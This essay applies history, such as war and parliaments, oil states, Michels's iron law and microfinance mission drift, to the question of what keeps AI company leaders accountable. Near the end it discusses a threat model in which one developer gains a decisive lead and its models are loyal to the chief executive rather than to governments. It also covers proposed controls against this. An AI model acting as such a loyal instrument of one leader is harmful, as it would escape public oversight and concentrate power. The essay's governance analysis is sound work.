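The French king borrowed 200,000 francs from Parisian merchants in 1522, and by 1715 the national debt had reached about 3 billion francs, or eighteen years of royal revenue. Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and others have since looked for evidence.

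*Window of Opportunity* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2023) covers 44 European monarchies and 848 conflicts between 1000 and 1599. It dates each country's parliament from the year when non-noble townspeople first joined a council that controlled taxes. A monarchy that had averaged one conflict a year for 25 years was 5.6 percentage points more likely to found a parliament in any given year than one that had not fought. If the peaceful monarchy had no chance of founding one, the warlike monarchy would have had a 76% chance of doing so over 25 years.

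War had this effect only after towns had won the right to govern themselves. Asian rulers fought just as often without founding parliaments. European kings relied on towns, rather than their own officials, to collect taxes, so a town could resist by collecting slowly. According to a Spanish maxim, subjects should never dispute the legality of a royal command but could put off obeying it indefinitely.

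Cox and colleagues do not claim to have proved that war caused parliaments. Their regressions also leave out seven monarchies that never founded a parliament, including Byzantium and Bulgaria, so the results are better evidence of when parliaments appeared than of whether they would appear at all. In *War and the Rise of Parliaments*, De Magalhaes and Giovannoni find a similar link between the risks of war and the calling of parliaments in England, Castile, France and Portugal.

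But war also helped rulers get rid of parliaments. Bosshart and Weigand (2025), in *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, used secret plans for troop movements to estimate how the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 affected individual towns. Rulers took on new powers to prevent plunder and organise supplies, then kept them in peacetime and used them for propaganda and repression. *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789*, by van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker, shows that parliaments lost influence in southern and central Europe after 1500 but gained it in Britain and the Netherlands.

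The closest thing AI developers have to war is the race to build better models, in which computing power takes the place of an army. Leaders go back to investors to fund the race, and investors can set conditions, as OpenAI's did in 2024. But those investors wanted fewer limits, unlike many of the king's subjects. Leaders can also use the race to justify secrecy and quick decisions at the top. As with wartime rulers, their reasons are sometimes sensible, and Anthropic had a sensible security reason for showing its full Risk Reports to fewer staff.

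Tilly's theory also applies to developers that do not have to ask outsiders for money. Many states that became independent in the 20th century got their weapons from foreign patrons, so their rulers never had to bargain with their own people for an army. Google DeepMind is in a similar position because Alphabet pays for its computing.

### Officials who make consent unnecessary

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), David Stasavage argues that many early rulers consulted their subjects because they did not know how much people produced and could not collect taxes without help. Chinese emperors had officials who could assess production and collect taxes, so they had much less need for assemblies. Because England's Parliament was well established before the Crown had a large bureaucracy, the two could then grow together.

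Cox and colleagues agree that the opportunity for new parliaments closed once rulers had their own tax officials. They cite an almost opposite argument by the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis, who thinks kings had to be powerful to make nobles attend parliament at all. Both arguments could be true of a king strong enough to make nobles attend but too weak to govern without them.

Leaders of an AI developer currently need employees, who can resist a project without resigning by working slowly on it. AI agents could do the employees' work instead, becoming the developer's equivalent of tax officials. If Stasavage's theory applies to companies, staff and boards should secure formal powers while leaders still depend on people, because staff and boards will have less to bargain with later.

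### Whether oil money frees rulers

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from payments from abroad, usually for oil, that few of its people help to earn. Its rulers can keep taxes low, so citizens may have less reason to demand a say in government. The rulers can also spend the money on favours for supporters or on the police.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this theory with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with its dependence on oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and the kind of government it already had. Oil would lower the score of a state as dependent on it as Kuwait or Nigeria by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of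 the money goes to them rather than to the government.

Ross also tried to find out why oil had this effect. States that relied more on personal and company taxes tended to be more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, so low taxes account for only a small part of it. Government spending and military budgets explained even less.

When Ross compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. In many of their tests, greater reliance was associated with more democracy. The link Ross found between oil and authoritarianism might therefore reflect other long-standing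 differences between countries with and without oil.

Ross and a colleague replied in *The big oil change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. In their view, oil strengthened rulers only after governments in developing countries took control of the profits. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of Kuwait with Sweden, although a government that runs out of money may fall for several reasons.

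For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a state's oil revenue is the free cash flow of a rich parent company. Revenue from AI models looks similar in some ways, since it comes from outside customers and only a few thousand employees help earn it. But a developer has to keep improving its models to keep those customers, while a country can sell the same kind of oil for decades.

Anthropic and OpenAI can keep little of their revenue because their costs are so high. If *The big oil change* is right that oil strengthened rulers only once they controlled the profits, revenue will free a developer's leaders from outsiders only when the developer has a large surplus. Anthropic could reach that point quickly if its sales keep growing faster than its costs.

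Accountability that already exists may last when new money arrives. Ross estimated that an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. He saw no obvious harm to democracy in rich countries such as Norway. These countries were already democracies when they found large amounts of oil, which again suggests that the order of events matters, although their wealth may also have protected them.

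### Why both sides have to grow

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only when the state is strong enough to enforce laws and society is strong enough to control the state. A state that grows faster than society's ability to restrain it becomes despotic, while people under a state that is too weak may live with feuds and rigid customs. They call the constant effort of state and society to keep up with each other the "Red Queen effect", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

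In an AI company, the chief executive and other managers would correspond to the state, and the board, trust, auditors and staff to society. Overseers can therefore gain powers and still fall behind management. Anthropic's trust now elects most of the board, but the trust still has five seats, as it did when the company was a small fraction of its present size.

The theory is hard to test because nobody can measure the corridor's width in advance. When a country becomes despotic, one can always say afterwards that its society was too weak. The theory is more useful as a reason to compare how fast each side is growing than for predicting what will happen to a particular company.

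### How organisations come to depend on their leaders

The sociologist Robert Michels studied European socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, in *Political Parties* (1911). He chose them because they preached equality, so they should have been among the least likely to let a few people take control. But a party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot decide everything in meetings, so it hires full-time officials, who learn how the organisation works and control its newspapers and funds. Members come to rely on these officials, who start to care more about keeping their jobs than about the party's original aims. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy".

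*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception. The American printers' union had two internal parties that regularly replaced each other in office. Its leaders earned about as much as ordinary printers, so losing an election was not a disaster for them. Printers also had their own clubs, where opponents of the leadership could meet and organise.

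Most employees of AI developers never had a vote on who led the company, so they could not lose one as it grew. Michels's theory applies better to directors and trustees, who have a formal right to decide but may depend on executives to tell them which decisions need making. The printers' example suggests that overseers need their own sources of information. It also suggests that leaders give up power more easily when they have less to lose, whereas leaders of the largest AI companies have a great deal to lose.

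### Why more committees need not mean more control

Peter Blau's *A Formal Theory of Differentiation in Organizations* (1970) used data on 53 American public employment agencies and about 1,200 of their local offices. Larger agencies had more divisions, job titles and levels of management, although each increase in size added fewer of them. A manager in a large office could supervise more people, which reduced the share of staff in administration. But a larger number of specialised divisions needed more coordination, which partly offset this saving. Blau compared agencies of different sizes rather than following the same ones as they grew.

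If AI companies follow the same pattern, they will acquire review committees and written procedures as they grow, whether or not anyone wants to restrain their leaders. A new safety committee is therefore weak evidence that leaders have become more accountable.

Suppose eight people review a model and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.5⁸, or about 99.6%. But if the chief executive can release the model anyway, none of them can stop it. A single reviewer with a veto and the same chance of noticing the flaw could stop the release half the time.

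Extra procedure can still be valuable because it gives a board, regulator or court a record of who knew what, which makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance. It is most valuable when someone who reads the record can also block decisions.

Companies may also adopt procedures to reassure outsiders. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many organisations set up the formal structures others expect while carrying on their work much as before. AI developers have good reason to do this when they face new laws or prepare to sell shares.

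### Microfinance and mission drift

Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people, and many began as charities before turning to commercial investors. Researchers have worried that these lenders would move to richer customers, because one large loan costs less to manage than many small ones. They call this mission drift and often measure it by average loan size.

In *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007), Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch studied 124 microfinance lenders in 49 countries and found that, among those that lent to individuals, larger ones tended to do less well at reaching poor customers. In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm followed nearly 400 lenders over 11 years, using larger average loans as a sign that lenders were moving away from the poor. Average loans had not grown across the industry, but lenders with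 higher profits or higher costs per customer tended to make larger loans.

Loan size is also an imperfect measure, because it can rise when the same poor customers become better off and want to borrow more. Loans can also stay small while a lender changes in other ways that critics care about. The Mexican lender Compartamos began as a charity and sold shares to the public in 2007. It still made small loans, mostly to women, but charged around 100% a year including tax. Muhammad Yunus, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, accused it of behaving like the moneylenders it was supposed to replace.

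AI developers have no measure of how well they keep to their mission that is even as good as loan size is for microfinance lenders. The number of safety reports a company publishes each year is unreliable, because it could rise while the company takes greater risks, or the reverse.

### Where a company differs from a state

The biggest difference between companies and kingdoms is that companies have to obey a state. California can sue OpenAI, and a court can order it to change how it works, while few people could give orders to a king. A developer also cannot tax its customers or send soldiers to collect what they owe. Investors can sell their shares and staff can resign, usually much more easily than a peasant could leave a kingdom.

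Bates and Lien's model implies that employees, customers and investors who can easily leave an AI company should get good terms. They often do, but in the form of pay, prices and returns rather than a say in how the company is run. A 17th-century merchant needed some say over government because the king could seize his property or drag him into a war, but a customer who dislikes an AI company can usually protect itself by going elsewhere.

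People outside the company have no such option if its model harms them. In the states Tilly studied, those who paid for the king's wars often suffered from them too, so their resistance could protect others in the same position. The victims of a dangerous AI model may have nothing to withhold from its developer, in which case m × T is zero for them.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) makes the related criticism that Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution without consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, and their version overlapped with the company's by only about half. Abiri complains that Anthropic ignored this experiment when it wrote the 2026 constitution.

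The comparison with ordinary organisations has different weaknesses. A microfinance lender can ruin its borrowers, but it cannot cause a global catastrophe. Some ordinary firms, such as chemical companies and nuclear operators, are exceptions, but they rely heavily on outside inspectors and regulators. The theories of Michels and Blau also assume that a large organisation needs many people, which may become less true of AI developers because their products could do most of their employees' work.

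The changes in these histories also took much longer than those at AI companies. In Cox and colleagues' study, six monarchies had their first self-governing major town in the 11th century. The median date of their first parliament was 1315, more than 200 years later. Anthropic's trust gained a board majority less than three years after the plan was published. Companies can copy an institution quickly, but they have less time to find out whether it works before the stakes rise again.

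### Conclusions that still hold

Leaders tend to listen to people they cannot easily replace, even where taxes and force play no part. This fits what happened at OpenAI in both 2023 and 2024. But the people a company needs will not necessarily ask for more safety. Such a bargain protects outsiders only if someone the company needs shares their interests, or if the law gives outsiders power of their own.

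There is weaker evidence that checks last longer when they exist before leaders become independent. It comes from comparisons between whole countries, which differ in many other ways. The case of OpenAI's nonprofit, which gave state officials the authority to intervene, suggests that an early check can be useful even if it does not survive in its original form.

Research on organisations supports a distinction between formal structure and control. Blau's numbers may not apply to AI companies, but a committee that cannot refuse anything lacks control in any kind of organisation.

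The history of states and firms does not support a general rule that growth makes leaders more or less accountable. War produced parliaments in some places and helped destroy them in others, and researchers still disagree about how oil revenue affects accountability. We cannot use the sizes of these effects to estimate how much a billion dollars of revenue would change an AI company.

### If AI makes companies more like states

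Some of the differences between companies and states may not last. Hall argues in *The Enlightened Absolutists* that lawsuits, regulation and competition can restrain a drug company that behaves badly, but might not restrain a developer with a decisive lead in AI. Any limits would therefore have to be in place before the developer gained that lead. Stasavage makes the same point about the order of events, but over a much longer timescale.

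An article in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence explains how such a lead might arise. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, that gap could become an enormous difference in ability. Police forces and armies might then have to rely on the leading company's models, because nothing else could protect them from equally capable attackers. If those models were loyal to the chief executive, the government would depend on agents that did not answer to it. The company might also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

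The article suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could build up a secret advantage. This would also give more people access to dangerous abilities, which safety frameworks are meant to prevent. The article also proposes training models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop executives from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to check that companies followed both rules. Keeping several companies at the same level might help too, but closer competition would leave each of them less time for safety.

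*AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* objects that people in the industry treat governments as passive. A winning company would need power over every government on Earth to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and governments have little reason to allow that. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, after the company refused to allow two uses of its models, supports this view.

But the same dispute showed how much a government can depend on a developer. Abiri reports that the American military used Claude to help identify targets during strikes on Iran in March 2026, after the government had ordered agencies to stop using it. Claude was too deeply built into classified systems for the military to remove it quickly.

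Tilly describes how European kings needed their most powerful nobles' private armies to fight wars, but those armies also made the nobles their most dangerous rivals. In France, the king's chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, began disarming the nobles in the 1620s, and the Crown took about another fifty years to gain a real monopoly of force. A government that came to rely on one company's AI for its defence would have a similar problem, but might have much less time to solve it.
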